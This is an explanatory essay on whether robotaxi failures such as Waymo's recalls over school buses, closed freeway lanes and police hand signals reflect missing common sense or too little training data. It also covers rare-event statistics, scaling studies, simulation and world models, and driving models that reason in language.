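Waymo has issued separate recalls over school buses, flooded roads, closed freeway lanes and police officers' hand signals. If these failures come from gaps in the training data, the company can hope to fill the gaps and eventually need fewer remote staff. If they come from a lack of common sense, new failures will probably keep appearing however many it fixes, and it will still need remote staff on call.

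### Two explanations

Common-sense reasoning means using everyday knowledge of objects, people and purposes to work out what an unfamiliar scene requires. The common-sense explanation is that driving systems lack this knowledge in a usable form, so they fail when every part of a scene is familiar but the right action depends on how the parts relate. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". A system could detect the person, the pole and the sign correctly in both scenes and still set off at the wrong moment.

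If limited generalisation explains the failures, the system should do well where it has had many similar training examples and badly where it has had few. For example, Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained no rain or construction zones, where such clothing is common. A system can learn to detect these people from enough pictures of people in yellow, without understanding their purposes.

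Many failures fit either explanation. *Two driverless cars crash into the same truck, prompting first Waymo recall* (Cuthbertson, 2024) describes one from December 2023. A Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Most people would expect a towed vehicle to follow the tow truck whichever way it faces, so the software may have lacked basic knowledge about objects. Alternatively, its training data may have contained hardly any vehicles travelling backwards at an angle.

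### What each explanation predicts

Engineers can't tell from a single crash whether a system lacks common sense or generalises too narrowly, but they can find out by fixing the failure and running new tests. Suppose they add 1,000 recordings of pickups being towed backwards to the training data. They then test the system on scenes that require the same inference but look different, such as a boat on a trailer or four people pushing a broken-down van.

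| Change | If common sense is missing | If generalisation is limited |
|---|---|---|
| A repair, then a variant that looks different | Car fails about as often as before | Car fails less often if the variant is close enough to the new examples |
| More varied training examples | Kinds of scene in the data improve, but new kinds don't | New kinds improve too |
| A reasoning step, with no new driving examples | Large improvement, if the part that reasons has everyday knowledge | Little improvement |

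Engineers can measure how far a repair carries over:

transfer = percentage fall in failures on new variants ÷ percentage fall in failures on the repaired kind

If failures with backwards pickups drop from 40% to 4%, a fall of 90%, and failures with the people pushing the van drop from 40% to 36%, a fall of 10%, the transfer is about 0.11, the second fall divided by the first. A low figure after such a narrow repair is consistent with both explanations. Engineers can test between them by adding trailers, tractors and shopping trolleys to the training data and measuring transfer to still newer scenes. If transfer rises to 0.3 and then 0.6, the system needed broader data. If it stays near 0.1, the system is probably learning what particular scenes look like without learning that connected objects move together.

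Tests of added reasoning are harder to interpret. The obvious way to add reasoning is to add a language model, but the model's training text also includes a great deal about towing. If the car then fails less often, the cause may be this broader training rather than the reasoning. A fairer test would compare the same model's answers when it responds immediately and when it first works through intermediate steps.

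### Is common sense just very broad generalisation?

Common sense may simply be generalisation from enough varied experience. Children see thousands of toys on strings, trolleys and prams, and that experience may be enough to teach them how a towed pickup will move.

The history of the Winograd Schema Challenge gives this view some support. Hector Levesque proposed the challenge in 2011 as a test of common sense. A typical question is what "it" refers to in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer, so the question seems to require knowledge of how objects fit together. By 2019, systems built on language models trained on huge amounts of text were answering over 90% of the questions correctly, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2023). The systems had passed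 the test without acquiring anything that Kocijan and colleagues were willing to call common sense.

If common sense is broad generalisation, the disagreement is about how much and what kind of experience a car needs. That still matters to a company deciding whether to pay for more driving data or for text and video about other things. More miles of driving would include few people pushing vans, while the text and video would include many more scenes in which one thing pushes or pulls another.

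Either explanation can also become impossible to disprove. Koopman writes that an automated vehicle that makes a mistake without an equipment defect has "by definition" met something it was under-trained on. Under that definition, no failure could be evidence against the generalisation explanation. To test it, engineers have to count the relevant training examples before looking at how the car performed. Koopman also writes that machine learning has no common sense and is "uneven at best at faking" it. If every success is treated as faking, no success could be evidence against the common-sense explanation. Critics therefore need to specify in advance what behaviour would change their minds.

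### Critics and developers

Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and former safety adviser to NHTSA, argued in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) that the AI in cars cannot understand a situation or its context as a person would. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction and analogy, argued more generally in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2018) that AI systems fail in odd ways because they do not grasp what situations mean.

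The psychologist Gary Marcus puts more weight on the number of rare cases. In his 2023 essay *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, he asks whether the field should develop new methods for "the endless array of edge cases" instead of persisting with the old ones. This combines the two explanations, since the failures come from having too little data on rare cases and current methods can't make up for it.

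In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gives an example of how people still help driverless cars, in which a remote worker tells a car to ignore the lack of a green signal because the power is out. In the earlier *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) named the human intervention rate as the key metric for self-driving cars.

Brooks has also made the clearest change of position since 2025. In 2018 Brooks predicted that 50 big American cities would not have driverless taxis, meaning taxis with no human help at all, before 2028. In summer 2026 Brooks decided to count services like Waymo's, whose remote staff can intervene, as driverless, while calling this a "watered down" version of the original idea. Brooks's explanation of why the cars need help has not changed.

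On the other side, Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building single networks that they say can reason like humans. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy gives the example of a car that waits for chickens to finish crossing the road but drives around geese that stay put. If the network learned this from recordings of human driving, it learned something about what the birds were trying to do without anyone programming it in. A few chosen examples don't show how reliably it does this.

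Nvidia's researchers partly agree with the critics. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which introduces a driving model that reasons in language, says that systems trained to imitate human drivers remain brittle in rare situations, where examples are sparse and causal understanding is limited. The researchers treat both problems as solvable with a different kind of training.

Waymo's position is harder to classify. It has moved from many specialised models to fewer, larger ones, which suggests confidence in broad training. But Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that Waymo had tried "pure end-to-end systems" and found that they did not meet its safety bar at its operating scale. He sees no "silver bullet" and thinks better AI can't fully compensate for missing sensors or maps. Axios points out that Waymo has a commercial reason to say so, because it has a long head start in sensors and maps. Waymo also has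 more driverless miles to judge from than its American rivals.

Koopman expects companies to need remote assistants for a long time, and thinks that catching enough rare cases to make the remaining risk acceptable is "easily a decade away", if anyone can do it at all. This forecast doesn't depend on whether the failures show missing common sense or limited generalisation. If new kinds of event occur faster than a company can collect examples, even a system that generalises fairly well could need help.

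### The collision on 8 May 2026

The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid summarises Waymo's filing for the hand-signal recall, numbered 26E087. On 8 May, a Waymo car approached an intersection where police were directing traffic, and it stopped at the line when an officer signalled. Cross traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer. Once the intersection seemed clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

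A crash report Waymo filed for Austin, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), probably describes the same collision, although the day in May is blacked out. It adds that an officer had directed the other car into the intersection. The Waymo car slowed to yield, and the cars' front corners hit. The report lists a speed of 8 mph and no injuries, but both cars had to be towed.

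AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* concludes that the car "apparently forgot" the order, and TecnoAndroid also blames a lack of memory. These are the journalists' own diagnoses. At least four are plausible:

- **No understanding.** The system treated the hand signal as a reason to stop at that moment. Nothing in it represented the fact that an officer's order stands until somebody withdraws it.
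- **No memory.** The system registered the order correctly but kept it only while it could see the officer. Driving software commonly keeps estimating the position of a pedestrian who walks behind a van. An order has no position to estimate, so the system needs some other way to store it.
- **Too few examples.** The system could store an order, but its training included so few hidden officers that it never learned to.
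- **A planning rule.** The order was still stored, but the planner gave more weight to the clear intersection.

The car's limited view was also a problem. A careful driver who can't see past a large obstruction creeps forward, whether or not an officer is present. Better handling of hidden traffic might have prevented the collision even if the car had lost track of the order.

### How to tell the diagnoses apart

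Waymo could start by checking the car's logs. If the order disappeared from the system's data when the officer went out of view, the planner did not overrule it. Memory was not the problem if the order was still there when the car moved off. Logs from a learned driving system may be less clear, because the order might exist only as a pattern across thousands of numbers. Engineers would then have to test whether they can recover it from those numbers.

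They could also replay the scene in a simulator and change one thing at a time.

| Diagnosis | What replays should show | Repair that should work |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Car moves off soon after losing sight of the officer, whatever blocks the view | Store the order |
| Too few examples | Car copes with common obstructions, such as a passing lorry, but not with rare ones | Add recordings of hidden officers |
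| Planning rule | Car waits while the intersection looks busy and goes when it looks clear | Give the order priority |
| No understanding | Car handles the repaired scene but fails when the order ends in an unfamiliar way | None of the above on its own |

The "no memory" and "too few examples" diagnoses overlap in a learned system, because a network with the capacity to store an order may not do so if its training examples never required it. If training on new recordings fixes the problem without changing the network's design, the network already had that capacity.

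The best test of understanding is to vary how the order ends. The officer might wave the car on, a second officer might take over, or both might get into their patrol car and leave. A system that only stored "stop" would wait indefinitely after they left. A system that drops the order after ten seconds would go too early behind a slow lorry. A driver who knows what the order is for would wait behind the lorry, and would cautiously go once the police had driven away. If the repaired car got all these right without having trained on them, it would be strange to say that it lacked common sense about officers, at least for driving.

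The time Waymo took to fix the hand-signal problem is weak evidence against a simple planning rule as the cause. Waymo started sending out updates in mid-September, four months after the collision. It finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. For the school bus fault of 2025, it decided on a correction on 30 October and began installing it on 5 November, according to NHTSA. Reordering two priorities should not take four months. But Waymo may have considered the hand-signal problem less urgent, or may have waited while it discussed with NHTSA how its cars should handle such intersections.

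A loss of memory seems to fit the filing best, because the car obeyed the officer while it could see them and drove on once it could not. The planning rule fits almost as well. If the car lacked the relevant knowledge entirely, that is less likely to be a limit of AI in general, since almost any current language model can explain that a driver should keep waiting when a lorry hides the officer. The car's own software may still lack that knowledge or be unable to use it in time.

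### The same test applied to other failures

The school bus fault is the easiest to diagnose because it appeared with a single software release. Too few training examples of school buses would not explain that timing. The release made two parts of the software interact badly, and the correction stopped the cars from prioritising keeping out of the bus's way over staying stopped.

A critic could answer that anyone who understood school buses would know that a bus with its stop arm out is not trying to leave. That fairly describes the software's mistake, but it is much less useful to engineers than the release history.

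The violations that followed the update are more ambiguous. Austin school officials counted at least five, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Koopman cites these violations and a Wired article about the district's failed attempt to help Waymo train its cars as signs that retraining may not fix a failure. Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad habits hard to remove. But Waymo reports no citations since March, so continued work may have succeeded where the first correction failed. NHTSA could check whether the improvement carries over between variants of the school bus encounter. In the case that prompted its investigation, NHTSA says, the car came from a side street on the bus's right. In the January case, in which a remote agent gave a wrong answer, the bus was on the other side of the road.

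The failures at closed freeway lanes fit the generalisation explanation reasonably well. But they recurred after each update, which we would expect from narrow repairs under either explanation. It would be useful to compare the failure rate per closure before and after each update, for layouts that were not in the training data.

Part of the freeway problem may have been missing information. The Phoenix construction zones were planned in advance, so an accurate, current map could have kept the cars away without their having to interpret a sign. Waymo's June remedy included operational changes to identify planned construction zones, according to NHTSA. An unannounced police traffic break would not be on any map. Rivers reports that a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past one, and a failure to understand what the officers were trying to do is a more plausible explanation there.

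At the dark traffic lights in San Francisco, Waymo's cars asked for confirmation as a precaution, so their requests don't show that they couldn't have managed alone. The requests are therefore weak evidence of missing common sense, although the situation is much like Brooks's example of the power cut. Waymo could test whether the cars needed help by recording what each one would have done before the agent replied. If the cars were right in 9,999 of 10,000 cases, the long waits came from a cautious setting and too few agents.

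Sensor problems are another ordinary explanation for the failures. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke. As Thirumalai says, "the AI can only make sense of what it sees". Engineers can test for a sensing problem by giving a person only the data the sensors recorded. If the person can't recognise the smoke either, better reasoning or more training probably won't help. The sensors recorded enough data if the person recognises it at once.

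### People misread rare scenes too

Hogan attributes the car's behaviour at the traffic break to missing common sense, but admits to having been "plenty confused" when first encountering such a break. Hogan still slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car, reasoning that an officer swerving across the lanes with lights on didn't want to be passed.

So common sense may be more about acting safely before understanding a scene than about reading it correctly. Koopman similarly describes drivers who notice that something "doesn't feel right" and reduce their risk to give themselves time to think. A driverless car could do some of this without understanding much, for example by slowing whenever a scene is unusual or by staying back when all the other traffic does. But it must first detect that the scene is unusual, and silent failures begin when it doesn't.

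Human drivers also fail to stop for school buses. Five passed the stopped bus in Austin in January, and Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers do this before deciding on the 2025 recall. Even if driverless cars and people made this error at similar rates, the causes could differ. Most drivers who pass a stopped school bus presumably know what the stop arm means but are inattentive or in a hurry. More training examples might help a car that misreads the scene but would do little for these drivers.

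A fair comparison would test human drivers in a simulator with the same hidden officer, closed ramp and towed pickup that the cars faced. If a third of the drivers also moved off when a lorry hid the officer, the 8 May collision would be poor evidence that the car lacks something people have, but if hardly any did, the critics' case would be much stronger.

### What public records can settle

Public records show a fairly clear cause for the 2025 school bus fault and make an ordinary explanation likely for most of the waiting at dark traffic lights. They aren't enough to establish what caused the closed-lane failures or the 8 May collision. Waymo left the "description of the cause" field blank in its NHTSA recall filings on school buses and freeway construction zones. It included some of the causes in the description of the defect instead. Those descriptions are detailed enough to identify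 the conflict over school buses, but not to show why the cars failed to recognise a construction zone.

More incident reports of the same kind would not help much, since either explanation can account for almost any single failure. Regulators would need to know how many similar scenes were in the training data before the failure, and how well the repaired car handles variants its engineers have not seen. NHTSA could ask outsiders to write 50 versions of the 8 May scene and have Waymo run them in simulation. If the car passed all 50, its true failure rate on such scenes would probably be below about 6%. If it failed 20, the pattern of failures would show whether it struggles with longer waits, unusual obstructions or orders that end in an unfamiliar way.

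## Can more driving data and simulation cover the rare cases?

If driverless cars fail because their training included too few examples of rare situations, a company can record more examples or generate them in simulation. Both methods should help with the kinds of situations that someone has already encountered or imagined, but neither is likely to cover every rare case. A growing fleet can also encounter more new kinds of situations each week, even as its cars improve.

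### The heavy-tail argument

Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that companies may be unable to make their cars safe enough by repeatedly driving until something fails and then fixing it. Whether this works depends on how the risk is spread across different kinds of events.

In each of two hypothetical cities, a car meets a dangerous surprise once every 1,000 miles. The first city has 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100,000 miles. The second has a heavy tail, with 100,000 kinds that each occur once every 100 million miles. If engineers fix 50 kinds, they halve the risk in the first city but reduce it by only 0.05% in the second.

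A large driving log can easily miss the events that matter most. Koopman compares it to a record of a million Powerball tickets, which almost certainly contains no grand prize winner because each ticket's odds are about 1 in 292 million.

The argument also applies to the industry's own safety process. As *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains, the international standard SOTIF sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and developers try to shrink the unknown, hazardous group. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if these scenarios have a heavy-tailed distribution, finding enough of them might cost too much, even if the car handles every known hazard.

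Waymo's cars have driven over 270 million miles since 2018 with nobody at the wheel, so at least one company has made substantial progress by fixing failures as they appear. But Waymo had remote staff on call, and Koopman regards the industry's use of such staff as an admission that it cannot cover enough rare cases through training.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that dangerous events are so rare, and driving involves so many variables, that a network has trouble learning from these events even when they are in its data. They consider this, rather than the shape of the tail, the essential problem.

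A network learns through many small adjustments. At each step, the training software takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and averages the results. Most ordinary driving contains little information about avoiding a crash, but it still adds random variation to the average. Liu and Feng compare this average with one that ignores the ordinary examples:

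variance with all examples ≥ 10ʳ × variance with only the rare ones

The rarity, r, is −log₁₀ of the proportion of examples that are safety-critical. If one in a million is critical, r is 6 and the variance is at least a million times as large, so engineers would need a million times as many examples to get an equally precise average.

The result assumes that the parameter adjustments from ordinary examples cancel out on average and that those from rare examples are no larger. Liu and Feng expect the second assumption to hold roughly at the start of training, when the parameters are random. Later, a network that drives well should make its largest errors on unfamiliar scenes, which would make those scenes easier to learn from. A factor of a million is therefore probably too pessimistic for most of training.

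Choosing the rare examples is difficult too. An earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng's *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), points out that the network must be trained on near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as on crashes. As a car becomes safer, it also produces fewer failures to train on.

Some of this is out of date. The 2024 paper says that no Level 4 vehicles were commercially available, although Waymo was already running a commercial taxi service. The learning problem also has partial solutions. Liu and Feng's method for safety testing, dense deep reinforcement learning, trains only on the critical moments, which greatly reduces the variance. Tesla has proposed a "shadow mode", which finds useful moments by comparing what a human driver did with what the software would have done. A driverless taxi has no human driver, but its remote staff can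 provide a similar comparison.

In *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a system that estimates when its competence is insufficient, asks for guidance, and learns selectively from rare events. In tests, it committed fewer safety violations and performed about as well as strong alternatives on the driving task. The method can't help when the car doesn't recognize that it needs guidance. If it works on real roads, a company that removes its remote staff too early would lose some of the examples its cars need to manage without them.

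### How much of the tail is still unseen?

A company can estimate this from its own logs, with a formula that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War:

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all cases seen

The reason is that any case in the log could have come last, and it would then have been new only if the log held no other case of its kind. The proportion of these one-of-a-kind cases is therefore a reasonable guess at the chance that the next case will be new.

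Suppose a company has logged 10,000 rare encounters, and 400 kinds appear exactly once (all figures in this example are invented). The chance that the next rare encounter is of an unseen kind is 400 ÷ 10,000, or 4%. If the company's cars drive four million miles a week and have one rare encounter every 10,000 miles, they have 400 rare encounters a week, and about 16 are of new kinds.

Driverless cars can handle some new kinds of situations correctly. Suppose they handle 99.5% of rare encounters of known kinds correctly, but only 70% of those of new kinds. Each week, they would fail about twice in the 384 encounters of known kinds and about five times in the 16 of new kinds. New kinds would make up 4% of the encounters but about 70% of the failures. Raising the success rate on new kinds from 70% to 85% would prevent more failures than perfecting the handling of every known kind, so better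 generalisation could help more than a longer list of fixes.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a kind of situation. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extended the formula to cover situations with too few examples and tried it on data from wearable motion sensors and hospital records. When they sorted the sensor data by activity alone, there were 14 kinds. When they also sorted it by sensor tilt and movement intensity, there were 78, and a larger share of the data fell into kinds with too few examples. A car company could likewise treat all lane closures as one kind or distinguish 50 layouts of cones. The finer division is more useful if the car can handle some layouts but not others.

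The formula also assumes that future driving will resemble the driving already logged. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warned that any software update or change in the surroundings can invalidate earlier experience. The software release that caused the 2025 school bus fault is an example.

Engineers can also estimate how much driving it would take to meet every kind of rare situation at least once. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many recorded scenarios a dataset needs to probably include every kind that occurs more often than a chosen rate. By similar reasoning, if 1,000 kinds of situation each come up once in 10 million miles on average, a fleet needs to drive about 100 million miles for a 95% chance of meeting them all. At four million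 miles a week, that takes about six months, but if each kind comes up only once in a billion miles, it takes nearly 50 years.

### Why a growing fleet can have more failures

A larger fleet collects rare examples faster, but it also has more chances to fail. For example, if failures per mile halve while the miles driven quadruple, the total number of failures doubles. Encounters with new kinds of situations can also increase in total even as they become less frequent per mile.

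| | Before growth | After growth |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per week | 4 million | 16 million |
| Failures per million miles | 5 | 2.5 |
| Failures per week | 20 | 40 |
| Rare encounters per week | 400 | 1,600 |
| Chance that one is of an unseen kind | 4% | 2% |
| New kinds per week | 16 | 32 |

Each passenger is safer after the fleet grows, but police, reporters and remote staff see twice as many failures, so the public could easily conclude that the cars are getting worse. A company might also need more remote staff in total, although fewer per car.

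### Waymo's study of scale

Waymo has tested how much prediction and planning improve with larger networks and more data. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 networks with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Each network received five seconds of scene data and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The data covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving, all with a human in control of the Waymo car.

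The researchers measured the prediction error, or loss, which is high when a network gives a low probability to what actually happened. They compared networks of different sizes at each of seven computing budgets. The lowest loss at each budget fitted this relation:

L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

C is the computation used in training, a and b are constants fitted to the results, and L∞ is the error that would remain however much computation was added. Because b is negative, every tenfold increase in computation removes the same proportion of the error above L∞. If b were −0.1 (an invented value), a tenfold increase would remove about 21% of that error, and halving it would take about 1,000 times the computation. A tenfold increase gives the best results when it is used to train a network about 4.3 times as large on about 2.8 times as many examples.

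Some of L∞ may come from people's unpredictability, the limited dataset, overlapping training examples or the simplified scene descriptions given to the networks, but the researchers could not tell which.

They then let the networks drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or if the distance it travelled differed greatly from the human driver's. Failures fell as training computation increased. This is encouraging because several earlier studies had found that better prediction did not lead to better driving. But the researchers caution that they tested too narrow a range of training computation to establish a precise law for driving performance.

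Average error is a very poor measure of how a network handles rare scenes. Suppose 99.9% of scenes are ordinary, with an average error of 1, and 0.1% are rare, with an average error of 10. A new network reduces the error on ordinary scenes to 0.9 but increases it on rare ones to 15. The overall average falls from about 1.01 to 0.91, although the network is now 50% worse on the rare scenes, where mistakes matter most. Real networks may well improve on both, but a lower average doesn't show that they do. The simulated drives are better evidence, because the researchers chose them to be interesting and diverse. But the results don't separate rare scenes from common ones, and stopping at a flood that the human driver had driven through would count as a failure.

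When Baniodeh and colleagues left the Waymo car's own movements out of the training data, the networks still learned to predict them from the movements of other road users. Ten miles of observing others helped as much as two or three miles of the car's own driving, so a fleet can learn something from how other drivers get past an odd obstacle. Baniodeh and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, who got significant gains by including more rare scenarios in their training data. Choosing the right examples may therefore help more than adding miles at random.

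### Replaying and altering recorded drives

The simplest simulation runs new software through a recorded drive to see what it would have done. The scene is realistic because it happened, but the recorded road users can't react. If the new software brakes earlier than the original did, the recorded car behind may drive straight through the simulated one. Waymo's scaling study therefore mixed recorded road users with simulated ones trained to imitate people. Engineers can check this kind of simulation by rerunning the original software and comparing the result with the real drive, or by comparing the simulated speeds and gaps with those in ordinary traffic.

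A replay of recorded driving can contain a situation that nobody thought of, but only after a car has been through it. Engineers can get more from each recording by changing the details. According to *A Survey on Safety-Critical Driving Scenario Generation* (2022), Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes and randomly varied their important features. Such variations are new versions of a known event, and they are useful for testing whether a fix works beyond the original case.

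### Searching for dangerous scenes

Random variation produces mostly harmless scenes, so researchers also search for dangerous ones. In adversarial scenario generation, software picks a vehicle in a recorded scene and alters its path until it threatens the car under test. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) instead starts from the moment of a collision and works backwards to find physically possible movements that could have led to it.

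A simulated event can be physically possible but still unrealistic. A driver could swerve across three lanes at the worst moment, but hardly anyone does. Engineers also need to know how often real drivers behave that way, or they may train a car to be too cautious in ordinary traffic. For very rare behaviour, there are few recordings to compare the simulation with, so the curse of rarity affects the simulator as well. Liu and Feng add that many search methods can handle only short scenes with a few moving objects.

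A search through simulated scenarios can find combinations of movements that no engineer had considered, but only by varying the features it is allowed to change. If it can alter only the paths and speeds of vehicles, it will never produce a scenario where a police officer's order still applies after a lorry has hidden the officer from view.

### Generating whole scenes

Learned world models remove some of these limits. A world model is a network, usually trained on large amounts of video, that generates what a camera would see next, including how the view changes when the car moves. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes one built on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind. Waymo trained it further to also generate lidar readings, which ordinary video doesn't contain.

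Engineers can control the simulation by changing how the car drives, rearranging the road and the other road users, or describing a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a lorry facing the wrong way and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. The company says the model can create situations its fleet has never observed, because Genie 3 learned from a much wider range of videos than Waymo's cars could record. Waymo can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation that includes lidar data, which it considers the most realistic option because the scene comes from a real recording.

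Waymo's clips look convincing, but its announcement includes no measurement of their realism. Waymo could test this by generating a scene that one of its cars has also recorded, running the driving software on both versions, and comparing the software's decisions. It presumably has no such recording for the tornado scene. The generated lidar deserves particular attention because a small error that people can't see might still change what the car detects.

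A world model could produce a situation that nobody had thought of if engineers let it generate scenes at random. In Waymo's examples of unusual scenes, however, somebody seems to have chosen the unusual element, such as an elephant, in advance. Somebody would also have to decide what the car should have done in each random scene, which is easy for a collision but much harder for an ambiguous hand signal. Koopman expects generated data to help with some unusual combinations but doubts that it will be sufficient, because world models also learn from statistical patterns in their own training data.

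Being able to simulate a flood does not guarantee that a driverless car can handle one. Waymo's announcement in February 2026 included a simulated cul-de-sac under floodwater, with furniture floating in it. In April, one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. This isn't strong evidence against training on simulated floods, because Waymo has not said whether it had done so, and a faster road may require a different response than a cul-de-sac.

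### What happened in new cities

Waymo's expansion tests how well its cars cope with places they have not learned from. By August 2026 the company was operating in 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In July it announced plans to remove the human supervisors from its cars in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, as Holt (2026) reported in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) described a further expansion during one week in October in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area.

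This pace is fairly good evidence that most driving skills carry over, since a company whose cars had to relearn each city could hardly expand so fast. It is weaker evidence about rare cases, because each city has its own weather and customs. Koopman's examples from Pittsburgh include residents using chairs to reserve parking spaces. If a fifth of the fleet's rare encounters took place in new cities, and 15% of those were of unseen kinds, the overall chance of a rare encounter being of an unseen kind would rise from 4% in the earlier example to 6.2%. The fleet would then meet about 25 unseen kinds a week instead of 16.

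Some of Waymo's failures do seem to result from new conditions. Its cars had trouble with floods in Texas and Georgia, which are much wetter than Phoenix. The closed-lane failures happened on freeways, which were new to its passenger service, although they were in areas Waymo already knew well, including Phoenix and San Francisco.

Other failures happened on familiar streets. Small (2026) reports in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* that after the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July, Waymo's cars blocked intersections and left some people stuck behind them for more than three hours. At least two cars drove over exploding fireworks, and one caught fire. Waymo has run a commercial service in California since 2022, so it had operated there on Independence Day before. But engineers can collect real examples of a yearly event only once a year, and the fleet is larger each time.

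A shortage of examples explains some failures less convincingly. The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems* reports that NHTSA found a "clear pattern" of automated vehicles interfering with first responders. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, describes a CNN investigation that also found disruption to emergency services, as well as close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. A fleet of nearly 4,000 cars must often encounter fire engines and ambulances, and the data for Waymo's scaling study already included emergency vehicles, construction zones and road closures. If its taxis learned from similar data, the examples may have been too few or too similar, or the cause may be something else, such as how the planner weighs one hazard against another.

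School bus violations have probably become rarer after software fixes, but cars kept entering closed freeway lanes despite such fixes. No public data show whether either failure is more common in cities where the cars have only recently started driving than in cities where they have driven for longer.

Waymo could measure what local data adds without waiting for more failures. It could train one version of its software with recordings from Nashville and one without, then test both on Nashville drives that neither had seen. If both did equally well on the rare scenes, the software would have learned to handle them from other cities. If the version trained with Nashville recordings did much better, Waymo could expect to need local recordings, and more help from its remote staff, each time it opened somewhere new.

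## Do driving models that reason in language cope better with unfamiliar scenes?

Language models are trained on text that describes burning cars, floods and police road blocks, including kinds of events that a company's own cars have never recorded. Several developers are therefore building driving models that describe a scene and reason about it in words before choosing a path. On recorded and simulated rare scenes, the best of these models do slightly better than models without language. However, their stated reasoning often doesn't match how they drive, and there is much less evidence from real roads.

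### From camera images to a path

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and text, and produces both text and a driving plan. Waymo's EMMA, from 2024, was an early example. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* shows EMMA, which is based on Google's Gemini, taking in camera images, the car's recent movements and a command such as "turn left", and producing the car's future positions. Understanding AI describes EMMA as a research prototype that was not ready for commercial use, though Waymo kept refining the approach.

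Nvidia's Alpamayo models are open, so outside researchers can download and test them. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced the first one that reasons. The model converts images from two front cameras into tokens, the small units that a language model processes. The language model then writes a short "chain of causation", which links a decision to its cause, such as moving right because a stopped truck blocks the left side of the lane. A second network, the action expert, produces the car's path.

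The action expert starts with a random plan, made up of 64 pairs of acceleration and steering curvature that cover about six seconds, and corrects it in small steps:

new plan = old plan + step size × correction

The correction depends on the current plan, the scene and the reasoning. Suppose the car should brake at 2 m/s² and the random plan has it accelerating at 1 m/s². A well-trained action expert gives a correction of −3 m/s², and ten steps, each applying a tenth of the correction, bring the plan to −2 m/s². Nvidia also tried having the language model write the path token by token, which took 222 milliseconds, compared with about 9 for the action expert.

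*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert can draw on what the language model has computed about the images, the car's movements and the text. The path can therefore follow the images even when the written sentence is wrong, and it can also depart from a correct sentence.

### A slow adviser or a teacher

Waymo runs a language-based model alongside a faster system that merges sensor readings. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is on fire but the lanes around it are clear. The faster system finds nothing in the way, but the language-based model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. Waymo said in August 2026 that such models are too slow for real-time control and poor at judging positions in space, so it uses them for "hints". On a freeway, these hints can arrive too late, as can a remote agent's answer.

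The other option is distillation, in which engineers train a large "teacher" model and then train a smaller "student" to reproduce its outputs. Waymo does this because its teachers are too big to run in a car. Nvidia offers its 34-billion-parameter model, Alpamayo 2 Super, for the same purpose, according to *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. Nvidia trained the model on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video, according to the company's *LLM Info*.

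In distillation, a student model is trained to reproduce what a teacher model would do in scenes that engineers choose. The car runs only the student, which may have retained too little of the teacher's general knowledge to handle a scene quite different from those in training. Distillation probably helps most with rare scenes that engineers included in the training.

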